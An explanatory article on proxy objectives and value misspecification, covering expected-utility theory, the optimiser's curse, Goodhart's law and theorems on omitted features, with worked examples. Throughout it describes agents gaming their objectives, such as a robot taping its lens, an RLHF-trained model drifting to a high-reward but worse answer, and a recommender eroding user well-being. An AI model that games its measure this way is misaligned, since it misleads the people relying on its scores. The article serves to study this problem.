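# Proxy objectives and value misspecification in expected-utility maximising agents

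## What are a proxy objective and an expected-utility maximiser?

A proxy objective is a quantity that an agent maximises in place of what somebody wants. A school that can't measure education directly tries to raise test scores instead, and a government that can't measure welfare tries to raise GDP. Proxies like these often work well enough when nobody optimises them hard. But an agent that searches widely for the highest-scoring plan may find one that the people who chose the proxy would have rejected immediately. AI safety researchers call the underlying fault value misspecification, which is a difference between the objective an agent has and the values its designers meant that objective to express.

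Stories about the problem are much older than computers. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) opens with King Midas, who wishes that everything he touches turn to gold. His food turns to gold as well, and he starves. Midas did want gold, but his wish left out that he also wanted to eat.

To turn a fable into something they can calculate with, theorists usually model the agent as an expected-utility maximiser, an idealised chooser from decision theory, the study of rational choice. People dispute how well real AI systems fit this model, but the main arguments about proxies are most exact when stated in terms of it.

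### Outcomes, plans and utilities

An outcome is one way things could turn out, described fully enough to include whatever matters. A plan (decision theorists mostly say "act") is something the agent can do, and a single plan may lead to any of several outcomes. A utility function gives each outcome a number, higher for better. The expected utility of a plan is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

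EU(a) = Σ P(o given a) × U(o)

Here a is the plan, P(o given a) is the probability of outcome o if the agent carries out a, U(o) is the utility of o, and Σ means adding up over all outcomes. An expected-utility maximiser chooses the available plan with the highest total.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of choosing whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Carrying it has a utility of 5 in any weather. Leaving it at home has a utility of 0 in the rain and 10 in the dry, so its expected utility is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, and the walker should carry the umbrella. If the three utilities change from 5, 0 and 10 to 4, 2 and 8, the outcomes stay in the same order, but leaving the umbrella now has an expected utility of 4.4, against 4 for carrying it. A proxy can therefore rank every outcome correctly and still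 lead an agent to choose the wrong plan, because when outcomes are uncertain, the best choice also depends on the sizes of the gaps between utilities.

Decision theorists infer the gaps between utilities from people's choices between gambles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of someone who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. This person considers a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, with the odds adjusted until it seems exactly as good as a guaranteed trip to Bangkok. If the chance of Cardiff is then 3/4, Bangkok's utility is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's. With Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, Bangkok gets 0.75; with Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, it gets 4. The zero point and the size of the unit are arbitrary, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit.

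True utility is the function that ranks outcomes as the people concerned would. Nobody can write it down in full. Using one such function for a whole group also assumes some way of weighing one person's gains against another's, which preferences alone don't provide. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth deliberately sets this problem aside because, he argues, proxies cause trouble even if there is a correct way to make these tradeoffs.

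### A robot that watches for dirt

Suppose a household robot gets 1 point if its camera sees no dirt at the end of the day, and 0 otherwise. The owner wants a clean floor, so true utility is 1 if the floor is clean and 0 if it isn't. The robot has two plans. It can clean the floor, which works with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves dirt in view, or it can put tape over the lens. The tape stays on with probability 0.95, and the floor stays dirty whether or not it does.

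| Plan | Expected utility on the proxy | True expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Clean the floor | 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Cover the lens | 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.95 | 0 |

The robot covers the lens. Its arithmetic is right, and it need not have any false beliefs. It may correctly believe that the floor is filthy, but the formula doesn't include the state of the floor. A spotless floor and a taped lens both score 1, so the robot chooses whichever is easier to bring about.

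The result is therefore sensitive to things the owner may never have thought about. A robot that cleaned successfully 96 times in 100 would clean, and so would a clumsier robot that couldn't reach the tape. An owner who had seen only those two robots at work would conclude that the camera score was a fine objective.

The obvious fix, a penalty for covering the lens, only stops the robot from using tape. Taking 0.16 off the score is just enough to do this, because the expected score for taping the lens falls to 0.95 × 0.84 = 0.798, just below the 0.8 for cleaning. But if the robot can also point its camera at the ceiling, and that works with probability 0.9, it will do that instead, because the expected score is 0.9.

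### What the representation theorems leave open

Why suppose that an agent maximises expected utility in the first place? Much of the answer rests on a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. They started from preferences between lotteries and imposed four conditions:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
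- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same chance of the same third prize does not change which of them is better.

An agent's preferences meet all four conditions if and only if the agent always ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function. The preferences determine that function except for its zero point and its unit. Leonard Savage later proved a related result that derives both the agent's probabilities and its utilities from its preferences.

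The standard defence of transitivity is that anyone who violates it can lose money for nothing. A person who would swap A for B, B for C, and then pay a little to swap C for A ends up with A again and slightly less money. Independence is harder to defend. Many people prefer a certain $2,400 to a gamble that pays at least that much in 99 cases out of 100 and nothing in the other. The same people often prefer a 33 in 100 chance of $2,500 to a 34 in 100 chance of $2,400. No utility function fits both choices, yet it is far from obvious that making both is foolish.

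Even if we grant all four conditions, they don't limit what the agent wants. The robot that tapes over its lens satisfies all of them, and so would a robot that cleaned the floor or spread mud on it. Neth considers the suggestion that an agent could avoid proxies altogether by just obeying the axioms, and finds that they give far too little guidance. Learning that an AI system was coherent in this sense would be no reason to feel safer, Neth argues, because the system could still kill everyone.

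A second gap is that an agent whose choices fit the formula need not contain anything that computes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits several philosophers with observing that the same preferences also fit a description in which the agent does not maximise expected utility and has beliefs that violate the laws of probability. An objective attributed to a system from the theorems alone therefore summarises its choices without describing how the system makes them.

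### Four kinds of proxy

A subset proxy depends on only some of the features that true utility depends on. A robot has a subset proxy if its score counts only dirt on the floor but the household also cares about its vases and its sleep. Midas's wish for gold was another. Most of the theory concerns subset proxies, partly because Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved a theorem about what happens to the features such a proxy omits.

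A tradeoff proxy counts every relevant feature but gets the weights wrong. In Neth's example, someone knows that value is a weighted sum of two features but has no idea what the weights are, so they just add the features together. Suppose true utility is 3x + y and the proxy is x + y. One plan yields x = 2 and y = 0, and another yields x = 0 and y = 3. The proxy ranks the second plan higher, 3 to 2, although its true utility is half as large, 3 rather than 6.

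A correlated proxy is something nobody values for its own sake, which the agent maximises because it usually accompanies something people do value. The dirt-free camera image, for example, correlates with cleanliness as long as cleaning is the only thing that changes the image. Covering the lens with tape also removes dirt from the image, so the correlation no longer holds.

The last kind is a proxy learned from judgements. Developers fit a model to people's ratings or comparisons and then train an agent to score well on that model, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training chatbots. The designer doesn't have to list what matters, but the fitted function tracks what people approve of when they look. Neth attributes flattery and deception in chatbots to this, because users like them. An owner who trained the robot by rating photographs of rooms would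 get a function that rates photographs, not rooms. It might well also be a subset proxy, since anything that never appeared in a photograph could not have influenced the ratings.

### Why designers use proxies anyway

Designers use proxy objectives mostly because they have no choice. Step counts, for example, are easier to collect than measurements of health. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe a firm that recommends content and cares about four things: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity take effort and money, and community well-being is extremely hard to measure. The designers build their metric from revenue and engagement quality. Designers also have to think of everything that matters and put it into the specification. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell compare this with commercial contracts,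 which routinely leave cases uncovered because thinking them through and drafting the clauses costs too much.

Neth describes the resulting dilemma in terms of broad and narrow utility functions. A broad function, sensitive to many features, might plausibly capture what people value, but no one can write it down and use it. A narrow function is usable but leaves things out. Sometimes it is possible to give up some utility to get a measure closer to true utility. Neth's rule is to do so if the amount given up is no more than the true utility lost by maximising the proxy. In the robot's case the loss is 0.8, the difference in true utility between cleaning and taping the lens, so the owner should be willing to give up as much as 0.8 to have someone inspect the actual floor. However, calculating the loss requires some knowledge of true utility, which was limited to begin with.

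Economists met this problem in monetary policy. In July 1975, Charles Goodhart presented a paper on British experience at a conference in Sydney. According to the Reserve Bank of Australia, the paper contains the first reference to what became Goodhart's law. The law holds that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control, in the wording of *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023). Central banks had targeted the measures of the money supply that had tracked incomes most steadily, and the links between those measures and incomes then broke down worst. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), a recollection posted on a central-banking blog, Goodhart describes the remark as a throwaway joke based on limited observation. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the popular version in 1997: "When a measure becomes a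 target, it ceases to be a good measure."

### The wish-granting device

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), a well-known thought experiment on the subject, describes an imaginary device called the Outcome Pump, which contains a tiny time machine. The user specifies an outcome, and the device keeps resetting time until that outcome happens. The device has no mind, and its input is a "future function" rather than instructions in English. This function sets the probability of a reset for each way things could go.

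The user's elderly mother is in a burning building, and the user, who is in a wheelchair, cannot go in. The user holds up a photograph to identify her to the device and sets the function so that the chance of a reset falls as she gets farther from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body out at great speed, which makes a reset very unlikely. The device also has a Regret Button, and its makers set the reset probability close to 1 for any future in which somebody presses it. As the user reaches for the button, a burning beam falls and crushes them before they can press it.

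If the user rules out explosions, the mother falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. Yudkowsky considers further patches and argues that the list has no natural end, because the user cares about her life, her health, whether the rescue traumatises her, what it costs other people, and what happens to the family dog. He concludes that "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality." The original wish had seemed safe only because people don't consider plans they would find monstrous. He compares this error to that of some early biologists, who expected selection for small populations to make animals breed with restraint. When experimenters imposed that selection in the laboratory, the result was cannibalism.

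The essay is about how much an objective has to contain. People have often read it as a claim that an AI would fail to understand what humans want, but Yudkowsky rejects that reading in a note added in May 2024. A machine could predict human values very well while pursuing something else.

The story depends on an assumption about how strongly the device favours some outcomes over others. Resetting time in this way multiplies the ordinary odds of each outcome by the chance that the device lets it stand. Suppose a fire crew has a 1 in 10 chance of getting the mother out, and an explosion that throws her clear has a chance of one in a million. The explosion becomes more likely than the rescue only if the future function favours it by more than 100,000 to 1. In the essay's example of a machine that spits out money, a payout ten times as large gets only ten times the odds. If the function favoured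 outcomes that weakly, the fire crew would almost certainly arrive first. An expected-utility maximiser does not favour a plan for being common. If blowing up the building is among its options and has the highest expected score, it blows up the building, however rarely anyone has done such a thing before. Optimisation pressure is how strongly a choice is driven towards high proxy scores, and one way to raise it is to search through more plans.

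## Why does picking the highest-scoring plan favour overrated plans?

Searching through more plans turns up more good ones, but also more plans whose scores are too high. An agent rarely knows a plan's expected utility exactly, so it works from an estimate that contains some error. Even if the estimates are as likely to be too low as too high, an agent that always picks the plan with the highest estimate will tend to pick one it has overrated. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*.

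### How selection biases an unbiased estimate

Smith and Winkler define a plan's "true value" as the figure an analyst would reach with unlimited time, money and computing power. The actual analysis might be a $50,000 consulting job, when the full one would cost millions. An estimate is unbiased if its average over many repetitions of the analysis would equal the true value. If the estimates are unbiased, someone who picked a plan before seeing them would get, on average, the value estimated for that plan.

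Even when the estimate for each plan is right on average, the estimate for the highest-scoring plan tends to be too high. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) goes through Smith and Winkler's simplest example, in which three plans all have a true value of 0 and the errors in their estimates are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average, so the agent's chosen plan falls short of its estimate by an average of 0.85. This average shortfall rises to 1.03 with four plans and 1.54 with ten.

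The chosen plan is the one with the highest estimate, and the best plan is the one with the highest true value. The chosen plan's estimate is at least as high as the best plan's, and its true value is no higher, so its overestimate is at least as large. Which plan is best doesn't depend on the errors, so the best plan's overestimate averages zero, and the chosen plan's must average zero or more. The proof doesn't require the errors to be normal, independent or equally large.

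The curse is weaker when the plans differ in true value. If the three true values are −1, 0 and 1, the average disappointment is 0.54 and the agent picks the best plan 73% of the time. If they are −2, 0 and 2, the figures are 0.21 and 92%. The original paper gave much smaller disappointments, 0.22 and 0.05, because of a simulation error that Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected.

The effect is also weaker when the plans share errors, because only errors that differ from plan to plan affect the choice. Suppose a company compares several ways of developing one oil field, and all the estimates use the same guess about how much oil is there. If the guess is too high, every option looks better than it is, but none gains an advantage over the others.

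### Disappointment and harm

An agent can be disappointed without having chosen badly. When all three plans were worth 0, no other choice would have done better. When they were worth −1, 0 and 1, the agent picked the best one 73% of the time, against 33% for a random pick. If the errors are independent and equally large, and the agent knows nothing else about the plans, the one with the highest estimate is the right choice. An agent that only compared plans in pairs, without estimating their values, would make the same choices but have no estimates for the results to fall short of.

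Estimation errors are more dangerous when their spread differs between actions, as an example from Yudkowsky shows. An agent chooses among ten actions. Five are worth 10 each, and the agent's estimates of them have a standard deviation of 2. The other five are worth −20 each, and the estimates have a standard deviation of 100. All ten estimates are unbiased.

The highest estimate among the good actions will be about 12. For a bad action's estimate to beat that, its error has to be about +32 or more. That is a third of a standard deviation, so it happens about 37% of the time. With five bad actions, the chance that none has an error that large is 0.63 to the fifth power, or about 10%. So the agent picks a bad action about 90% of the time. On average it expects about 99 and gets about −17, whereas choosing at random would give it −5.

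*The best cause will disappoint you* (2026), an essay about ranking charities, simulates a milder case. The true effects of 30 charities average zero, with a standard deviation of 100 lives saved per million dollars. The estimation error has a standard deviation of 50 lives for half of the charities and 200 for the other, more speculative half. A donor who takes the highest estimate picks a speculative charity 93% of the time, and this is usually a mistake. Ignoring the speculative half saves nearly twice as many lives.

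Yet even the naive donor does much better than chance, since a random pick would save nobody on average. A high estimate for a speculative charity is some evidence, though weak, that the charity is good. Yudkowsky's agent does worse than chance because the actions it misjudges most are also the worst ones. Large errors alone would not have caused this, since if all ten actions had been worth 10, the agent would have been wildly overoptimistic but lost nothing.

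### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to distrust each estimate according to how noisy it is. The agent starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution for how good plans of this kind usually are, and uses Bayes' rule to combine it with the estimate. If the prior and the errors are both normal, the corrected value is a weighted average:

corrected value = α × estimate + (1 − α) × prior mean

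α = 1 / (1 + (standard deviation of errors / standard deviation of true values)²)

For the better-understood charities, α is 1 / (1 + 0.5²) = 0.8, so an estimate of 250 lives becomes 200. For the speculative ones, α is 0.2, so the same estimate becomes 50. The agent then picks the plan with the highest corrected value. If every plan has the same prior and equally noisy estimates, the correction doesn't change the ranking, so the agent makes the same choice but expects less value from it.

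With this correction, the agent in Yudkowsky's example picks a good action practically every time if its prior matches the true values of the ten actions, which have a mean of −5 and a standard deviation of 15. α is then 0.98 for the good actions and 0.02 for the bad ones. A bad action with an estimate of 99 gets a corrected value of about −3, while a good action with an estimate of 12 stays at about 12. For the agent to choose the bad action, its estimate would have to be about 770, which would require an error of nearly eight standard deviations.

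However, the agent has to know how noisy its estimates are. If it believes the errors for the bad actions have a standard deviation of 10 when the real figure is 100, α for those actions rises to 0.69, the estimate of 99 becomes 67, and the agent goes back to picking a bad action about 88% of the time. If it makes this mistake about just one of the five, it picks that one about 35% of the time. Selection now favours plans whose noise the agent has underestimated, so errors in its beliefs about the noise cause the same problem that errors in the estimates caused before.

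These numbers are hard to estimate. *The best cause will disappoint you* points out that nobody observes the true effects of charities directly, so evaluators have to guess both the spread of true effects and the spread of errors. Treating shared errors as independent leads to overcorrection. Partly for such reasons, the charity evaluator GiveWell makes no explicit correction for the curse, although it discounts some weak evidence. For example, it multiplies the estimated benefit of deworming programmes by 0.13 because that estimate rests almost entirely on follow-ups to a single experiment.

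Many people in AI safety learned about the remedy from Muehlhauser's *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (2011), which calls the solution "rather straightforward". Abram Demski, a researcher on the theory of AI agents, at first agreed that it dealt with this kind of error but changed position in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019). Demski objects that Bayesian reasoning rules out predictable disappointment only if the prior is right. An agent with a bad prior can see its plans fall short repeatedly without ever fully correcting the bias.

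Demski thinks calibration is more promising. A calibrating agent checks its past estimates against what happened and adjusts for any consistent error. This should work for the sorts of plan the agent has tried often, but it offers much less protection with extreme scores, which the agent has rarely or never seen. *AISC team report* (2023), from the research programme AI Safety Camp, argues that the highest-scoring actions usually lie far from those for which designers have good data, so an agent choosing among them has to rely heavily on its prior.

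There is some evidence of this from AI systems. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) studied language models that rewrite their own instructions. At each step, the model proposed four new versions and scored them on a small set of questions. In the basic version of the loop, the best one replaced the current instructions if it scored higher. After the first rewrite, only 4% to 39% of proposals, depending on the setting, were real improvements. With a set of 16 questions, the final score was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than the model's accuracy on questions not used in the selection, compared with 1 to 5 points higher with 256 questions.

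Hu and Tang also tested a Bayesian rule whose prior came from pilot runs, but over whole runs it did no better than keeping whatever scored highest. In theory, if every proposal is slightly harmful and each step uses new questions, such a loop can make a model steadily worse even though every step looks like a gain. Performance declined in some exploratory runs, but not in their preregistered study. They often found that results fell short of the scores used for selection, but they found no reliable evidence that selection left the models worse off.

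### When the error is in the objective

Even an agent that predicts its plans' scores perfectly can choose overrated ones if the score is a poor guide to what people want. Yudkowsky calls this extension of the optimiser's curse "Goodhart's curse". Let U be the proxy and V true utility. Every plan's U equals its V plus a gap, U − V. A search for high U therefore favours both high V and large gaps, although the agent isn't aiming for the gaps.

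Errors of estimation tend to shrink as an agent learns more about the world, but errors in the definition of U do not. If the household robot learned more about adhesives, it would tape over its lens more reliably. A more capable agent also searches more plans, and may find gaps that a weaker one would have missed. (Whether uncertainty about its objective, or people shouting at it to stop, would hold such an agent back is a further matter.)

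*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) shows that collecting new data doesn't necessarily help either. Analysts often fit a model to past outcomes, use it to find the best policy, and then use a model to predict how much that policy will help. Careful analysts fit a second model to separate data for the prediction, so that the same random noise can't influence both steps. But both models may simplify the world in the same way, and if they share mistakes, picking the highest-scoring policy will favour policies that both models overrate.

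Bastani and colleagues tested this by simulating the assignment of refugees to cities where they are likely to find work. In their simulation, no policy could beat random assignment, yet a standard method from the literature gave estimated employment gains of around 60%. Published estimates for real refugees, using methods of this kind, had ranged from 22% to 75%. One of the teams behind those estimates has since measured gains without relying on a predictive model, so the real programmes may well work, but the model-based estimates were poor evidence that they did.

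Goodhart's curse does not always make optimisation harmful, and Yudkowsky concedes that nobody has convincingly worked out exactly when it does. Suppose that V and the gap are independent and normal, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If an agent takes the highest-scoring of 10 plans, U averages about 2.2 and V about 1.1. If it takes the highest-scoring of 1,000 plans, U averages about 4.6 and V about 2.3, so disappointment and true utility both roughly double. In this case, picking the highest U available is the best way to get a high V, however many plans there are.

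Yudkowsky contrasts this with an AI that maximises smiles as a stand-in for happiness. It might fill the world with molecule-sized smiley faces, which contain no happiness. If it maximised human happiness instead, there would also be more smiles than usual. The proxy is therefore fairly high where true utility is highest, but its own maximum is elsewhere, at a point with zero true utility. Yudkowsky treats this asymmetry as a hint about the missing conditions. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, later proved part of an answer by showing that the effect of maximising a proxy depends heavily on how common very large gaps between the proxy and true utility are.

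### Four ways a proxy can come apart from its goal

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms, often found in combination, that can make a measure diverge from the goal behind it. In the first, which they call regressional, the measure equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high measure also selects for noise, as in the example with 1,000 plans. They say that no inexact measure can avoid this. Results therefore fall short of expectations, but when the noise is as well behaved as in that example, more selection still brings more of the goal.

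In the other three, the relationship itself can break down. Extremal Goodhart happens when selection pushes the measure into a range where the old relationship no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds what it can measure. Someone who had learned in ordinary weather how measured wind speed relates to damage would underestimate the damage from a hurricane, and more data from ordinary weather would not reveal the problem.

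Causal Goodhart happens when someone changes a measure in a way that doesn't advance the goal. A teacher who changes the marks in the grade book raises the average grade, but the pupils learn nothing more, even though high grades may have been excellent evidence of learning before the teacher changed them. The household robot's tape raises its camera score in the same way.

Adversarial Goodhart involves another agent with its own goals. In the usual story, which may not be true, the British authorities in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras, some people bred cobras to collect it, and India ended up with more cobras than before. In such cases, the measure's effect depends on how other people respond to it, so its past record is little help in predicting what will happen once money is attached.

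### A reward that predicts well and trains badly

Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, gives a small example of a reward that looks trustworthy before training but does damage afterwards. A language model can answer a prompt in three ways. Each answer has a true probability of being acceptable and a score on an irrelevant feature that the reward includes by mistake. The reward is 0.6 times the probability plus 0.4 times the feature score.

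| Answer | How often the model gives it | True acceptability | Irrelevant feature | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

Before training, 74.3% of the model's answers are acceptable. The correlation between reward and acceptability is high, about 0.88, because A and B make up nearly all of the answers and the reward ranks those two correctly. But the least acceptable answer, C, has the highest reward.

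Gans then trains the model with the usual RLHF method, which raises the expected reward while penalising the model for moving away from its original behaviour. The penalty is λ times the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The trained model gives each answer with a probability proportional to the answer's original probability times exp(reward / λ), so a smaller λ means stronger optimisation. As λ approaches zero, the probability that the model gives answer C approaches 1, and the acceptance rate falls towards 40%.

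Gans reports the two ends of this process. The same formula also gives the values in between:

| λ | Share of answers that are C | True acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 2% | 74% |
| 0.1 | 4% | 82% |
| 0.035 | 7% | 86% |
| 0.01 | 23% | 78% |
| 0.005 | 69% | 55% |
| Approaching 0 | 100% | 40% |

Training helps at first because it replaces B with A much faster than it brings in C. A's reward is 0.14 higher than B's, while C's is only 0.02 higher than A's, so the second difference matters only when λ is very small. The acceptance rate peaks at about 86%. If a developer kept lowering λ because of this improvement, the model would be worse than the untrained one once λ fell below about 0.008, even though the average reward would have risen at every step.

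## What happens to the things a proxy leaves out?

The reward in Gans's example failed because it counted something irrelevant. A subset proxy instead leaves out something people care about. Damaging the omitted things doesn't in itself change the agent's score, but they often take up money, time or space that the agent could use to raise it.

In *Of myths and moonshine*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) noted that when an objective depends on only some of a system's variables, an optimiser will often set the others to extreme values. If people care about one of those other variables, they may hate the outcome. Russell compares this to the old stories about genies, in which the genie grants a wish exactly as stated, even when the person wanted something else.

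Russell wrote "often". Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell built a model in which it always happens, and then worked out when it leaves people worse off.

### A world with a budget

In their model, a state of the world is a list of numbers, one for each feature that people care about, and higher numbers are better. For a household, the features might be the cleanliness of the floor, the condition of the vases and the amount of sleep the owners get. The model has four other parts:

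- Each feature has a floor, which is the lowest value it can take.
- A cost function gives the resources that each state uses, and only states within a fixed budget are possible. Raising one feature while the others stay the same always uses more resources, and lowering one always frees some.
- True utility depends on every feature and rises with each of them.
- The proxy depends on only some of the features and rises with each of those.

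All of these functions are continuous, so tiny changes in the features never cause sudden jumps in cost or utility.

The agent starts in some state and changes it gradually, staying within the budget and pushing the proxy towards its highest possible value. The model doesn't otherwise specify the agent's route. It contains no uncertainty, so the agent chooses a state of the world directly instead of a plan with several possible outcomes. Neth suggests adding uncertainty by letting each number stand for the expected value of a feature under some plan. The results still hold, but true utility then depends only on those expected values, so it can't reflect, for example, a wish to avoid plans under which everything might go wrong at once.

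Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if an agent settles in a state that maximises the proxy, every feature the proxy omits is at its lowest possible value. Suppose a robot that maximises cleanliness had settled in a state where its owners still got some sleep. The robot could reduce their sleep slightly without lowering the proxy, which doesn't depend on sleep, and use the resources this freed to make the floor a little cleaner. That would raise the proxy, so the original state didn't maximise it.

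This proof does not depend on how much cleanliness the robot gains for each hour of sleep lost. If taking away an hour of sleep added only a thousandth of a point of cleanliness, the robot would still do it, and would keep doing it until no sleep was left.

True utility doesn't appear in the proof either, so, as Neth points out, the theorem also covers correlated proxies. Suppose people care only about x, and an agent maximises y because the two have usually risen together. If x and y compete for the same resources, the agent will reduce x to its minimum. Neth suggests that this explains why correlations disappear under optimisation pressure. The theorem doesn't cover proxies that count every feature but weigh them wrongly, but *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) gives a condition under which some proxies that depend on every feature are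 also catastrophic.

### A website that maximises revenue and engagement

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply the model to their content-recommendation firm, whose true utility is the sum of revenue, engagement, diversity and well-being. The squares of these four quantities can add up to at most 100, a limit that represents users' finite attention and the finite space on the screen. True utility is highest, at 20, when each quantity is 5, which uses the whole budget (4 × 25 = 100).

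The designers' proxy is revenue plus engagement. The site starts with a chronological or random ranking, so diversity and well-being are high. Suppose diversity and well-being start at 6 each, revenue and engagement start at 2 each, and no feature can fall below 0. The table shows the starting state, then the highest true utility possible at each proxy score.

| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | True utility |
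|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (start) | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.74 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 (end) | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

True utility rises and then falls because of what Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call sensitivity, which is the true utility gained per unit of resource spent on a feature. Because the budget limits the squares of the features, each additional unit of a feature takes more resource than the last. At the start, another unit of revenue takes about 4 units of resource, while a unit of well-being takes about 12, so moving resources from well-being to revenue gains much more true utility than it loses. When both are at 5, the gain and loss are equal. Once revenue is at 7 and well-being at 1, the agent still gives up well-being for revenue, at a rate of about seven units to one. The last step in the table raises the proxy by 0.14 and lowers true utility by 1.86.

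The four features are interchangeable in the formulas, so the agent ends with a true utility of 14.1 whichever two the designers put in the proxy. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own simulation, every pair eventually left the firm worse off than it was at the start.

### When the agent needs what its proxy omits

The proof depends on the assumption that lowering an omitted feature always frees something the agent can use. This is often false. If a website's users become miserable enough, they leave, and revenue falls. A revenue-maximising agent would then have a reason to keep users' well-being above its floor, but only at the level that is best for revenue.

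The forum post *AGI is likely to be cautious* makes a related objection to Russell's remark. An agent that wants to make as many paperclips as possible can't be sure how the universe works or who else is in it. If it does something drastic and irreversible, it may later find that it has ended up with fewer paperclips. The post therefore argues that an intelligent agent would avoid extreme settings and concentrate on learning first. One commenter replied that learning could require extreme measures too, such as using a sizeable part of the Earth's resources to build a telescope. The post concedes that such caution probably doesn't make human survival more likely, since the agent could store people's DNA in case it needed them again. Such an agent protects an omitted feature only as long as that feature might help with the proxy.

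The theorem also assumes that the agent gives omitted features no weight. Wang and Huang relax this assumption in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026), using a model that the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published in 1991 to explain why employees neglect work that is hard to measure. In Wang and Huang's version, an AI system divides a limited amount of effort among several qualities of its work. An evaluator scores only some of these qualities, but the system also gives some weight to everything its designer values. Wang and Huang prove that the unscored qualities generally get too little effort. The system abandons an unscored quality completely only if even the first bit of effort spent on it would do more good elsewhere.

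Suppose a system has 10 units of effort to divide between two equally important qualities, each equal to the square root of the effort spent on it. The best split is 5 and 5, which gives a total quality of 4.47. If the evaluator scores only one quality, and the system's behaviour depends half on the score and half on what the designer wants, the split is 8 and 2 and the total is 4.24. If the score accounts for 90% of its behaviour, the split is 9.9 and 0.1 and the total falls to 3.46. Neglecting the unscored quality entirely would give 3.16, so in this example a little concern for it improves the total only slightly.

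### How bad can the outcome be?

Reducing a feature to its minimum is not always harmful. If the minimum is high enough, people may not mind much, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say the result "may not even be suboptimal". They therefore prove another theorem about how low true utility can go.

This theorem uses a condition called compactness. It holds if, for every level of true utility, the states that reach at least that level and fit within the budget, ignoring the floors, form a compact set. A set of points in ordinary space is compact if it includes its own boundary and doesn't stretch out to infinity. These sets always include their boundaries because cost and utility are continuous, so the condition only requires that they don't stretch out to infinity. Roughly, someone who kept changing the world in any one direction would eventually either exceed the budget or push true utility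 below the chosen level.

Suppose the condition holds, and take any proxy, any feature it omits and any level of true utility, however bad. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the floor for that feature is low enough, maximising the proxy eventually brings true utility down to that level or below. If the condition fails, an agent can maximise at least one proxy while true utility keeps returning to some fixed level, however low the floors are.

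The first half of the proof uses the fact that a continuous function has a highest value on a compact set. So among the feasible states with a true utility of at least, say, −100, one has the highest proxy score. The agent can beat that score by giving up a little more of the omitted feature, as long as the floor leaves room for this. The new state scores higher than every feasible state with a true utility of at least −100, so its own true utility must be below −100. As the agent pushes the proxy towards its maximum, it eventually passes that highest score, and true utility stays below −100 from then on.

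An example from Neth shows how this works. There are two features, happiness (x) and beauty (y), and true utility is x + y. The budget requires that 2^x + 2^y be at most 20, and the proxy is x alone, perhaps because beauty is hard to measure. The agent drives beauty to its floor and spends everything on happiness. Neth sets both floors at 0, but the theorem is about what happens as a floor gets lower:

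| Floor for beauty | Happiness at the end | True utility at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| −1 | 4.29 | 3.29 |
| −10 | 4.32 | −5.68 |
| −100 | 4.32 | −95.68 |

Happiness cannot exceed 4.32, because 2^4.32 is already about 20. If the floor for beauty is −100 instead of 0, the agent gives up 100 more units of beauty to gain 0.07 units of happiness.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell present the website as another case of this theorem, but its budget formula fits the theorem only for values of zero or above. Because the formula uses squares, a well-being of −3 would take up as many resources as a well-being of 3. The agent would therefore stop at zero, which limits the loss, and true utility would end at 14.1 even if the floors were far lower.

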